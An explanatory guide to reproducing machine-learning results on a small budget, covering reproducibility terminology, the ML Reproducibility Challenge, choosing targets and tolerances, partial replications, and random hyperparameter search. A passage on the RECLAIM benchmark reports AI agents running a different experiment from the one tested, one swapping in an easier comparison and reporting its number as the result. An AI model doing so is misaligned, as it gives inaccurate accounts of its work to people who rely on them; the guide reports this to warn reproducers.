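# Reproducing a published machine-learning result with limited resources

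## What a reproduction study does

In a reproduction study, people other than a paper's authors try to obtain its results again, with or without the authors' code. Most machine-learning papers report how well a computer program learned some task from examples. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers often struggle to reproduce one another's work, even though experiments run entirely on a computer ought to be easier to copy than those in biology or physics. Some of the trouble comes from mistakes in the original, but much of it arises because the reproducer has less to work with than the authors had.

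### From experiment to table

In a typical paper, researchers might try to show that their new method, A, is better at naming the species of bird in a photograph than an older method, B. B is the baseline, an existing method against which a paper compares its own.

The authors start with 50,000 photographs that experts have labelled, and split them into three sets. The program uses the training data (40,000 photographs) to adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers fit the labels. The authors use the validation data (5,000) to choose between versions of the program. They save the test data (the last 5,000) for the end, because a version chosen for doing well on certain photographs will tend to score higher on those than on new ones.

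Most of the choices concern hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training or sampling and that the program does not learn from data. A typical example is the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the program makes at each step. The authors can't calculate the best value in advance, so they try several. A trial is one run with one hyperparameter setting, and the tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, used on one method. In random search, a common approach, the authors draw settings independently at random from a stated search space, train once with each, and keep the one that does best on the validation data. For example, they might run 30 trials for A.

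Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the program's starting state and shuffle the photographs. The computer generates them from a starting number called the seed, and changing the seed changes the result of an otherwise identical run. Fixing the seed helps, but Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that rounding errors and differences between machines can still change the results. So our careful authors train A under five seeds with its best setting, see test accuracies between 83.6% and 84.9%, and print the mean, 84.3%, in bold. B reaches 83.1%, a gap of 60 birds on 5,000 test photographs.

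That bold figure came from 35 training runs, but a reader sees only one number. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a computational-linguistics conference, covers much of the missing detail, including the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds for each hyperparameter, how the authors chose the values, and the validation score for each test score. A reporting gap is any detail that is needed to repeat the experiment but that the paper and its released files omit or state inconsistently. Papers often omit even the spread of results across seeds. On the 2019 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, Pineau and colleagues found. Theory papers made up about 9% of submissions, so they explain only part of that share.

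### The number and the claim

The claim that method A beats method B rests on two measurements, 84.3% accuracy for A and 83.1% for B, and on an unstated assumption that the comparison was fair to both methods.

A reproduction can support a paper's claim without matching its numbers. Suppose a second team trains both methods and gets 82.6% for A and 81.3% for B. Neither number matches the table, but A leads by about as much as before. A reproduction can also match a published number and still cast doubt on the claim. Suppose a third team gets exactly 84.3% for A, then discovers that the authors had barely tuned B. When the team gives B the same 30 trials as A, B reaches 84.5%.

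This is why a reproducer needs a target result, the specific number or comparison that the study sets out to recover, fixed before any run. The target needs a tolerance too, meaning the distance from the reported value within which a reproduction counts as a match. With a tolerance of half a point, the second team misses if its target was A's accuracy and succeeds if its target was A's lead over B. Someone who picks the target after seeing the results can nearly always find one that matches. (What a miss implies about the original claim is a harder matter, and depends on what else differed between the two experiments.)

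Other sciences also separate a paper's numerical results from the inferences its authors draw. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) cites Goodman and colleagues and the US National Academies for this distinction. In machine learning, the inference is often minimal. Raff and colleagues complain that in much of the literature, a method is called "better" simply because it has more bold numbers in the table.

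### Rerunning, reimplementing and testing on new data

The quickest kind of reproduction is usually a rerun, which executes the authors' released code. It shows whether the released files produce the published number, but not whether the code is correct. If a bug in the authors' script let test photographs leak into the training data, a rerun will repeat the error and still produce the published 84.3%.

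In a reimplementation, the reproducer writes new code from the paper. The organisers of the ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge, an early effort to recruit reproducers, called this a higher bar and noted that it can expose anomalies in the authors' code. But when the new result differs from the published one, the bug may be in either program, so released code is still useful for comparison, even to a team writing its own.

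Testing on new data instead checks whether the finding holds for photographs the authors never had. If A scores 71% on birds from another continent, that is worth knowing, but it does not contradict the 84.3%. Using a substitute dataset can look similar, but in that case the reproducer wanted the original data and could not get it.

Any of these can also be a partial replication, covering only some of a paper's experiments or covering them at reduced scale.

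The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, has its own vocabulary:

- Repeatability: the same team gets the result again with the same experimental setup.
- Reproducibility: a different team gets it with the same setup. For computational work, that means using the authors' own artifacts, such as their code.
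- Replicability: a different team gets it with a different setup, using artifacts that it developed independently.

Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" to mean what it now calls "replicated", and vice versa. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced the swap, which brought ACM's usage into line with other sciences but did not change badges already awarded. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

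Pineau and colleagues use yet another scheme, which depends on whether the data and the analysis stay the same.

| What the second team does | Nearest ACM term since 2020 | Pineau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the authors' code on the authors' data | Reproducibility | Reproducible |
| Writes new code, keeps the authors' data | Replicability | Robust |
| Runs the authors' code on new data | No exact fit | Replicable |
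| Writes new code and uses new data | Replicability | Generalisable |

Different hardware also makes a study harder to classify. Pineau and colleagues treat a change of computer as small enough to ignore. Researchers on the FABRIC project, who ran other people's code on different machines, placed their work between ACM's definitions of reproducibility and replicability. They considered it closer to replicability when they had to run a GPU benchmark on machines without GPUs.

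Researchers use these words inconsistently. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them into eight topics. ACM's three meanings together covered about 45% of the papers. The largest topic, at 19.8%, was model selection, or how to decide which of two methods is better. Others included researchers' incentives, keeping old software working, and the quality of labels. Raff and colleagues are also inconsistent about "adaptability". Their table defines it as the original authors trying their code on new data, but their text says a different team does this. Describing what the second team did is usually safer than relying on any of these terms.

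### What a reproducer may lack

The usual shortages are of compute, data, information and time.

The compute needed for a reproduction varies widely. The 35 runs for method A might each take an afternoon on one graphics processor, or a week on a hundred. Pineau and colleagues name the game-playing system AlphaGo and the language model BERT as work that most researchers could not attempt to repeat, although other groups did reproduce both within months. Students in the 2018 challenge started with about $50 of cloud credit each, and instructors could ask for up to $1,000 per student.

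Data may be confidential, as it often is in healthcare and finance, or may have disappeared since publication. Authors with private data can also report results on a public benchmark, so that outsiders can check at least some of the results.

Akella, Koop and Alhoori (2023), in *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"*, read 70 reports by people who had reproduced machine-learning papers. Available code was among the most helpful things. The main difficulties were missing steps in the algorithm, missing details of the model's architecture, and smaller omissions. Missing hyperparameters and the need for heavy computing also limited what the reproducers could check. Akella and colleagues count all 70 as successful reproductions, so people who gave up might well rank the obstacles differently.

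*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) allowed at most 40 hours of focused work per reproduction study and dropped studies that needed more hardware than the team had. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers, and his longest effort took four and a half years, on and off (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019).

One shortage often leads to another. If the bird paper omits its learning rate, a reproducer has to run extra trials to find it.

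### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Much of what is known about reproducing papers on a small budget comes from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a recurring event. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched it around the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Participants picked a paper submitted to the conference, tried to replicate its experiments, and posted a report as a public review. The organisers told them to think of themselves as inspectors and to report which parts of the paper they could reproduce, and how much computation, time, labour and correspondence with the authors it took, rather than just give a pass or a fail.

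Teams did not have to reproduce everything. A team without enough graphics processors to run the new method could check only the baseline. The organisers thought this worthwhile because authors do not always implement or tune baselines as carefully as their new methods.

The timing suited graduate courses, and students did most of the work. Participants took on 123 of the 981 papers submitted to ICLR 2018. In the NeurIPS 2019 edition, participants from 73 institutions took on 173 papers. According to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), one University of Amsterdam course supplied 9 of the 23 reports accepted in the 2020 edition. Partial replications were allowed, but reviewers turned down some of the course's other reports for covering only a fraction of the original work or for offering no new insight. The 2022 edition accepted 45 of 74 submissions, according to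 *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023).

Reports from the 2020 and 2021 editions mostly follow a template, and instructors have built coursework around it. The *Rubric for Reproducibility Projects*, from one university course, shows what goes under each heading:

- Scope of reproducibility. The claims under test, as a numbered list, with at least one that was central to the original paper.
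- Methodology. The model, the data and how the team split it, the hyperparameters, the code, and the computing cost, both as the team estimated it beforehand and as it turned out.
- Results. Each result tied to a claim and compared with the original figure.
- What was easy, and what was difficult. These two headings are the ones that Akella and colleagues mined for their list of obstacles.
- Communication with original authors. Whether the team wrote to them, and what it learned.

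A report in this form is useful even when the numbers fail to match, because the next person can see where the effort went.

Publishing in the challenge has also become more respectable. Its early reports appeared in ReScience, an open journal for replications of computational work. In 2023 it moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a mainstream journal in the field. It held its first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an official track at NeurIPS in 2026. The organisers wrote in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement that no major machine-learning conference had given the challenge a dedicated home before, and they repeated the 2018 view that a paper is never simply reproducible or not.

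NeurIPS welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. TMLR must accept a paper first, and the committee of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge then checks only that it suits the track. The papers stay in TMLR's proceedings and are not added to those of NeurIPS. The challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers, due for presentation in Sydney on 10 December 2026. Two examine the same paper on interpreting a simple kind of neural network, and another two examine the same method for making recommendations fairer. The best-paper award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers.

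## Choosing what to reproduce on a small compute budget

A machine-learning paper may contain dozens of experiments, and a reproducer with one GPU can usually run only a few of them. Most such reproductions are therefore partial, and how much they show depends on which experiments the reproducer picks.

### From a list of claims to one target

The reproducer first lists the paper's claims and the experiments that support each one. "A beats B at naming birds" and "A beats B at every model size" need different evidence, and the second takes far more compute to check. For each claim, the reproducer then looks for the experiment in the paper that would establish it with the least compute.

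*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, made this search into a rule. Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed a "match target" for each paper, consisting of the configuration that needs the least compute to establish the paper's central empirical claim and the result the paper reports for it. Papers usually emphasize their largest model or full set of benchmarks, but a smaller experiment in the same paper often supports the same claim.

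The running example is *SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a method for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts only 512 numbers that shape its text prompt. It finds better values by making small changes and observing their effect on the output, which avoids backpropagation, the usual way of calculating corrections. The paper covers 11 datasets and several versions of CLIP. The goal is to reproduce only its 79.42% test accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, using one mid-sized version of CLIP and 16 labelled examples per class.

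The next step is to estimate the cost. Salunkhe and colleagues multiply the number of processors by the hours and by a factor that converts the original hardware into H100-hours, meaning hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. SharpZO used one A100 for 12.7 minutes, which at a factor of 0.32 is about 0.07 H100-hours, or 14 cents at their price of $2 an hour. But 12.7 minutes is the time SharpZO took to reach an accuracy that every method in the comparison could reach, and a run to 79.42% may well take longer. Underestimating the time hardly matters on a job this small, but it could use up the whole budget on a job that takes a week.

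Papers rarely report the compute required directly. Salunkhe and colleagues could take only 20 of their 100 compute estimates from the papers and had to work out the rest from other information, such as the configuration or comparable experiments. A reproducer with working code can instead time a short stretch of training. If 200 steps take a minute and the paper trains for 100,000 steps, one run will take a little over eight hours.

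Reproducing a published result is often affordable. Across the 620 papers eligible for RECLAIM, the median match target needed an estimated 3.95 H100-hours, or about $8. A language model produced most of these estimates without a human check. They cover only the target experiment, so tuning and failed runs cost extra.

The last thing to settle is the tolerance, which should be smaller than the margin on which the claim depends. RECLAIM uses the tolerance stated in the original paper, or 5% of the reported value if none is stated. For SharpZO on EuroSAT, 5% gives a range from 75.4% to 83.4%. The best rival method, ZIP, scored 74.19%, so even a run at the bottom of that range would beat it. The 5% rule would work badly on ImageNet, another of the paper's datasets. SharpZO scored 71.60% there, so the range would extend down to 68.0%. A rival method, BBT, scored 70.15%, so a reproduction could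 count as a match even if SharpZO scored lower than BBT.

The agent has to match a number for 62 of the RECLAIM papers, beat a stated baseline for 21, and clear a threshold for 14. The EuroSAT target is a number to match, although the claim is that SharpZO improves on other methods. Checking the improvement would also require running ZIP, which took 251.4 minutes to reach the accuracy that SharpZO reached in 12.7. Running ZIP would still be worthwhile, because its reported results on EuroSAT differ by more than SharpZO's lead. The original ZIP paper, which limited the number of queries to the model, reported 64.60%, and Yang and colleagues got 74.19% when they ran ZIP for longer.

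The reproducer should write all this down before the first run, because an easier experiment nearly always turns up. In 46 of the 400 agent runs on RECLAIM, the agent ran a different experiment from the one the claim was about. Before writing any code, one agent replaced the comparison it was meant to test with another that looked "cleanest to implement", and it then reported the number from the replacement. People face the same temptation, and a dated note of the target at least makes the switch visible.

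### What each saving gives up

Dropping datasets is the simplest way to reduce compute. One dataset is enough to show that a method can help, or to refute a claim that it helps everywhere, but it can't confirm that the method wins on all 11 or establish its average margin. The margin also varies by dataset. With the version of CLIP in the match target, SharpZO beats its best rival by 5.2 points on EuroSAT but by only 0.12 points on photographs of food. A reproducer who picks EuroSAT because the difference is large enough to detect should say so, since the paper's typical margin is smaller.

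Testing on a sample of the test set works when the expected difference is large. On EuroSAT, CLIP with no tuning scored 47.60% and SharpZO scored 79.42%, a gap that a few hundred images would show clearly. A smaller gap is harder to detect. In the previous section's bird example, method A classified 60 more of the 5,000 photographs correctly than method B, so on a sample of 500 it would lead by about 6, and an unlucky sample could easily erase that lead. Sampling also saves little unless testing uses much of the budget, as it does when every answer requires a call to a large commercial model.

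Running fewer seeds has a similar effect. A's five seeds ranged from 83.6% to 84.9% and B scored 83.1%, so a single run of A could show a lead of 0.5 to 1.8 points. One seed can support a claim of a ten-point improvement, but testing whether a method is more stable from run to run requires multiple seeds.

Smaller models and shorter training usually save much more compute. The compute needed to train a language model grows roughly with its size multiplied by the amount of text it trains on, and researchers usually increase the two together, so a model with 130 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about an eightieth of the compute of one with 1.2 billion. With either cut, a reproduction can still test whether the method works at the reduced scale. But results at that scale sometimes don't carry over to large models or long training, so they can't always test claims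 about those.

### Whether small-scale results carry over

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measured this for optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Papers proposing replacements had typically claimed that theirs trained a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

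Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. In six of the settings that needed less compute, they tuned every hyperparameter, changing one at a time until no change helped. In six other settings, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. This search would have taken too much compute to run for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters, so they fitted curves to the results from the 12 settings and used them to predict good values for the few optimizers they tried at that size.

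To measure speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, to a curve for each model size:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β come from the fit. If a rival optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens, and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup is 1.3.

The best optimizers' speed advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. These optimizers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times as fast at the next two sizes, and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, the faster training no longer produced a better model on practical tests, with AdamW averaging 67.15% across ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98%. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the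 standard amount of training text.

Reproducing the Muon comparison only at 130 million parameters would show a real speedup, but the speedup is smaller at 1.2 billion. The small experiment would still be useful, because many of the published twofold speedups did not appear even on small models. Wen and colleagues attribute the published figures largely to weak baselines. When they tuned only the learning rate in a recipe that several of the earlier papers had copied, the AdamW baseline became up to twice as fast.

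Shorter training can mislead in two ways. First, the learning rate usually decays towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimizers may cross as it does, so stopping a long run early can rank the wrong method first. A reproducer can avoid this by planning a short run in which the learning rate decays fully. Second, even then the result applies only to that length of training. Muon was the best of the optimizers compared at one to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

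Whether the speedup shrinks with model size is still disputed. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had used poor hyperparameters for the larger models, where careful tuning takes too much compute. They worked out how the learning rate should change as a model gets wider and deeper, and made weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, the speedup quickly vanished as models grew.

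Small errors in hyperparameters matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. If loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, then a small relative change in loss corresponds to a change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, and at that value a 2% difference in loss is equivalent to a 40% difference in compute. (A 5% tolerance on loss would therefore hide every speedup in this dispute.)

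Wen and colleagues checked their predicted hyperparameters with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and came within 0.003 of the best loss. But that search was for AdamW, and the predictions for Muon may have been further off. The two studies also used different training data, so neither settles the question. A reproducer with little compute can therefore treat a result from a small model as support for the claim at that size. If the advantage disappears on a larger model, badly scaled hyperparameters are one possible reason, and the reproducer should rule them out before blaming the method.

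### A partial replication that ran out of memory

Arnekvist and Kalpakchi (2019), in *[Re] Learning to Learn By Self-Critique*, did a careful partial replication on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. Antoniou and Storkey's original paper is about teaching a program to recognise new categories from one or five labelled examples of each. Their method adds a "critic", a second network that lets the program keep adjusting itself using the unlabelled test images. They claimed that this improves an existing method called MAML++, even when the backbone, the network that does the recognising, is large and strong. The claim about strong backbones mattered to them because improvements to weak systems often fail to carry over to strong ones.

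Arnekvist and Kalpakchi wrote the critic afresh from the paper, on top of published code for MAML++. They ran each experiment with three seeds and compared the critic only with their own version of the baseline. On the small backbone, accuracy rose in all four tests:

| Test | Original paper, without → with critic | Reproduction, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | 52.15% → 52.52% | 51.41% → 55.38% |
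| Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples | 68.32% → 70.84% | 69.25% → 70.42% |
| Birds, 1 example | Not reported | 55.62% → 57.92% |
| Birds, 5 examples | Not reported | 68.19% → 69.96% |

Both papers report a gain from the critic, but in the original it was clear with five examples and negligible with one, while the reproduction found the opposite. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in two of the reproduction's four tests, so the evidence that the critic helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of improvement.

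With the large backbone and one example per category, the baseline reached 39.35% on Mini-ImageNet against a published 58.37%, and 31.23% on birds against 67.48%. With five examples it ran out of memory, and so did every attempt to add the critic, so the claim about strong backbones went untested. More memory alone would not have fixed this, because improving a baseline at least 19 points below its published accuracy would have shown little about a strong system.

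Memory also limited the critic. In the full design, the critic takes in the backbone's parameters, and Arnekvist and Kalpakchi calculated that a single layer would then need about 32 terabytes. They tested a simpler version, also reported in the original paper, in which the critic takes in only the backbone's predictions. The completed experiments took roughly 120 hours of computing in total. A reproducer who estimates only computing hours could easily miss a memory limit like this, but one trial step at full size will usually reveal it.

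In the 70 ReScience reports that Akella and colleagues surveyed, the obstacles that limited what reproducers could check included heavy computing requirements, missing hyperparameters, and difficulty with the algorithm or the experiments. Arnekvist and Kalpakchi ran into all three. Difficulty with the algorithm or the experiments was the second most common limit in reports that only reproduced the original work, but none of the reports that combined several papers into something new mentioned it.

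### Proxies and the "toy-scale" verdict

A proxy, unlike a partial replication, measures something other than the paper's method and treats the result as evidence about that method. Both appeared in a 2026 challenge in which people used coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The challenge covered 2,226 papers, according to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

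Participants published their work in public logbooks, and an automated judge gave a verdict on each of a paper's claims. Hugging Face (2026), the AI company that ran the challenge with the research site alphaXiv, set the points:

- Full reproduction or full falsification: 2 points.
- Toy-scale reproduction: 1 point.
- Anything else: 0 points.

A paper with five claims could earn up to ten points. A "toy" reproduction was one with reduced scale or scope, such as part of the data, a proxy task, or a model far below the original's class. Replacing the paper's language model with a similar open one did not make a reproduction "toy", as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution and the logbook documented the change. This helped with papers that relied on expensive commercial models, though a result from a different model is weaker evidence about the published number.

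Under Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, an agent could use a toy version only if the real setup was unavailable or infeasible. It had to label the version as a toy and state what had prevented it from using the real setup. Each logbook also needed a table comparing the scope, hardware, computing time, cost and outcome of the reproduction with those of a full replication. The same kind of table would be useful in any partial replication.

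In one public logbook, the proxy experiment was far removed from the claim it was meant to test. The original paper describes a way for language models to process long texts in segments, and one of its claims is that this cuts peak memory use about sixfold on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The logbook's author sent ten short maths problems, twice each, to a commercial model that does not use the method. The model solved three of them. The author presents this as toy-scale support for the memory claim and for a claim about the method's design, marks the paper's other four claims as inconclusive, and estimates the logbook's score at two points.

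The experiment didn't run the segmented method or measure memory, so the memory claim would have been equally believable with ten correct answers, three, or none. Before running a low-compute experiment, a reproducer can ask which outcome would make the claim less believable.

This claim can be tested at small scale with little compute. A reproducer could run a small open model on texts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, with and without the segmented method, and record the peak memory each time. If the saving grew with the length of the text, that would support the claim at this scale, but it would not test the sixfold figure at 128,000 tokens. If there were no saving at any length, that would cast doubt on the claim.

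## Re-tuning hyperparameters with random search

If a paper reports its hyperparameters, a reproducer should try those before searching for new ones, because they take one training run and a search takes dozens. At about $8 a run, the median for RECLAIM's targets, 20 trials would cost about $160. If the reported settings give the reported number, no tuning is needed. If they don't, something else probably differs between the two experiments, such as a bug or another version of the data, and the reproducer can look for it. Someone who tunes first may find settings that compensate for a bug and never notice it.

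Re-tuning makes sense when the paper omits settings, or when the reproducer has changed something that the best settings depend on. A smaller substitute dataset may call for shorter training, and Wen and colleagues' study of optimizers showed that the best values can shift with model size. Hardware can also force such a change. Suppose the program in the bird paper was corrected after every 256 photographs, but the reproducer's graphics card has room for only 32. Each correction is then based on fewer photographs and is noisier, so the published learning rate may well be too high. The reported settings are still worth one run, because it shows how much the change matters and suggests where to search.

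Authors report their final settings more often than how they found them. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the bounds of the search.

### The procedure

Random search needs very little code:

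1. List the hyperparameters to tune, with a lower bound, an upper bound and a scale for each.
2. Decide how many trials the budget allows.
3. For each trial, draw a value for every hyperparameter at random, ignoring the results of other trials.
4. Train once with each setting and record the validation score.
5. Keep the setting with the best validation score.
6. Train again with that setting under several fresh seeds.
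7. Evaluate those models on the test data once, and report the mean and the spread.

The sampling scale matters most for the learning rate, whose useful values can differ by factors of ten. To draw log-uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.1, the reproducer draws u uniformly between −4 and −1 and uses 10^u. On average, a third of the trials then fall in each tenfold range. A plain uniform draw would put about 90% of them between 0.01 and 0.1, and fewer than 1% below 0.001.

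Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, suggest starting with a log scale for any hyperparameter that must be positive and a linear scale for one that can take any value. For one confined between two limits, they suggest a logit scale, which gives more room to values near the limits, such as 0.99 and 0.999 for a quantity that cannot reach 1. These are starting points, and people often use a linear scale when the range is narrow. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, did so for most of the settings when they trained DeBERTaV3, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

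| Hyperparameter | Range | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Log |
| Passes through the training data | 1 to 4 | Linear |
| Batch size (examples per correction) | 16 to 64 | Linear |
| Warm-up (share of the first pass spent raising the learning rate) | 0 to 0.6 | Linear |
| Dropout (share of the network switched off at random in training) | 0 to 0.3 | Linear |

They ran 48 trials, although the model typically reached high accuracy within the first two to six.

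The reproducer can drop or repeat a trial that failed because a machine lost power. But if training broke down because the learning rate was too high, or the batch did not fit in memory, the failure is a result, and the reproducer should record it as a bad score.

Fresh seeds matter because the best setting in a search usually owes its score partly to luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and changing the seed moves the score by about half a point (one standard deviation), roughly as it did for method A. The best of the 20 will then score about 0.9 points above its true level on average, by luck alone. Retraining it with fresh seeds removes that advantage. For the same reason, the search does not use the test data.

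### Why random draws usually beat a grid

Grid search, the older alternative, tries every combination of a few chosen values. With three values for each of seven hyperparameters, that means 2,187 trials. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued that a grid wastes most of its trials because only a few hyperparameters usually have much effect.

If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values. The reproducer doesn't have to know which hyperparameter matters, because each random trial draws a new value for every hyperparameter.

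To check whether this holds for real problems, Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks on eight image datasets and fitted a statistical model that predicted the validation score from the settings. Of seven hyperparameters, between one and four mattered on each dataset. The learning rate mattered on all eight, but the others varied. For example, network size was important on one dataset and the penalty on large weights on another. A researcher who designed an efficient grid for one dataset would therefore need a different grid for the next. Even a grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 trials.

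Bergstra and Bengio found that eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. They then widened the search to include ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful. In this larger space, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than it had in the smaller one.

In *Revisiting Random Search for Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization*, Rabe reimplemented the experiment on three of the datasets and got nearly identical results. On rotated handwritten digits, eight random trials again beat the 100-trial grid. With only one or two trials, Rabe got some very low scores that did not appear in the original results, and attributed them to leaving out the gradual reduction of the learning rate during training.

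Random search also suits someone with borrowed or unreliable machines, because each trial is drawn independently. Trials can run in parallel on however many processors are free. The reproducer can add trials if more compute becomes available, or stop when it runs out. The completed trials still form a valid random search, whereas a half-finished grid might have skipped every high learning rate. Random search is also easy to report, because another person can repeat it from the ranges, the scales and the number of trials.

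### How many trials to run

Let q be the probability that one random draw lands on a good setting, for example one of the best 5%. A single trial misses with probability 1 − q. Because the trials are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one hits is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Trials (n) | Best 10% | Best 5% | Best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
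| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

The formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters, so 59 random trials give a 95% chance of finding at least one configuration in the best 5%, whether there are two hyperparameters or twenty.

But "the best 5%" means the best 5% of the range the reproducer chose, and the formula holds even if that range is useless. Suppose method A needs a learning rate near 0.0003 and the reproducer searches between 0.01 and 0.1. After 59 trials, the search has almost certainly found one of the best settings in that range, but even those settings may be poor. The best guides to a sensible range are the published settings, the defaults in the authors' code and papers on similar methods. If the winning trial lies close to a bound, the reproducer should widen the range and sample again.

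Very wide ranges require more trials, though. If doubling the width of the learning-rate range on the log scale adds only bad settings, a 5% chance of drawing a good setting in each trial falls to 2.5%. A 95% chance of drawing at least one good setting then takes 119 trials instead of 59.

Even with a good range, a setting in the top 5% may score well below the best one. On plain handwritten digits, Bergstra and Bengio found that searches of four or eight trials often did as well as much longer ones, which suggests that an eighth to a quarter of the space was about as good as the optimum. On rotated digits over photographic backgrounds, results still varied considerably after 16 or 32 trials.

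Lourie and colleagues explain how fast random search approaches the optimum. They argue that near the best setting, the loss rises roughly as a quadratic function of the distance from it. If seed noise is ignored, the share of draws whose loss is within d of the best possible loss is proportional to d^(k/2), where k is the number of hyperparameters that matter. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes about 2^(k/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many when two hyperparameters matter, four times as many when four do, and 32 times as many when ten do. They compared the theory with 1,024 training runs in each of three settings, one of which was training a small language model, and it fitted well over the best third to half of the search space.

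The first few trials can also reveal problems unrelated to tuning. In one of Bergstra and Bengio's experiments, good settings were so common that four trials scoring below 70% would point to a fault elsewhere. A reproducer whose first ten trials all fall far short of the published number should probably look for bugs before running another 50.

### Searching by hand or adaptively

An expert can sometimes manage with fewer trials than random search. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with an earlier search on deep belief networks, an older kind of network with up to 32 hyperparameters. The earlier researchers had combined small grids with their own judgement, using an average of 41 trials per dataset. With 128 trials, random search found a better model on one of the eight datasets, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. But another expert would make different choices,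 which is why Dodge and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible approach.

In adaptive search, a program uses the results so far to pick the next setting. This often finds good settings sooner, but at least some trials have to wait for earlier ones to finish. The trials also stop being a fair sample of the search space, because the program returns to the regions that did well.

In *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts*, Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti (2023) measured how much the search strategy distorts an estimate of performance. They used a benchmark with results from 39,419 training trials, so they knew the true performance of the family of networks they were studying. They then estimated that performance from small samples chosen by different search strategies, repeating each search ten times. The estimates were too high by 5.8% with random search, 8.1% with an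 evenly spaced quasi-random sequence, and 198% with TPE, a common adaptive method.

The paper's text doesn't entirely match its numbers. Fostiropoulos and colleagues describe random search as closest to the truth, but a strategy that sampled only from regions of high accuracy had an error of only −1.4%. They also write that the two strategies that sought high variance gave underestimates, but one of them overestimated by 49%. They don't recommend a strategy, and conclude only that comparing methods tuned with different strategies is misleading.

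A reproducer who only wants a good setting can still use adaptive search. Random search is better if they also want to report how hard the method was to tune, because the formula above and the curves below assume independent draws.

### What score to expect from a given budget

If a paper reports the best score from 50 trials and the reproducer can run only 10, the reproducer's best score will probably be lower, even if everything else is identical. Dodge and colleagues therefore proposed that papers report the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number run. These values can be calculated from the search's existing scores, so no extra training is needed.

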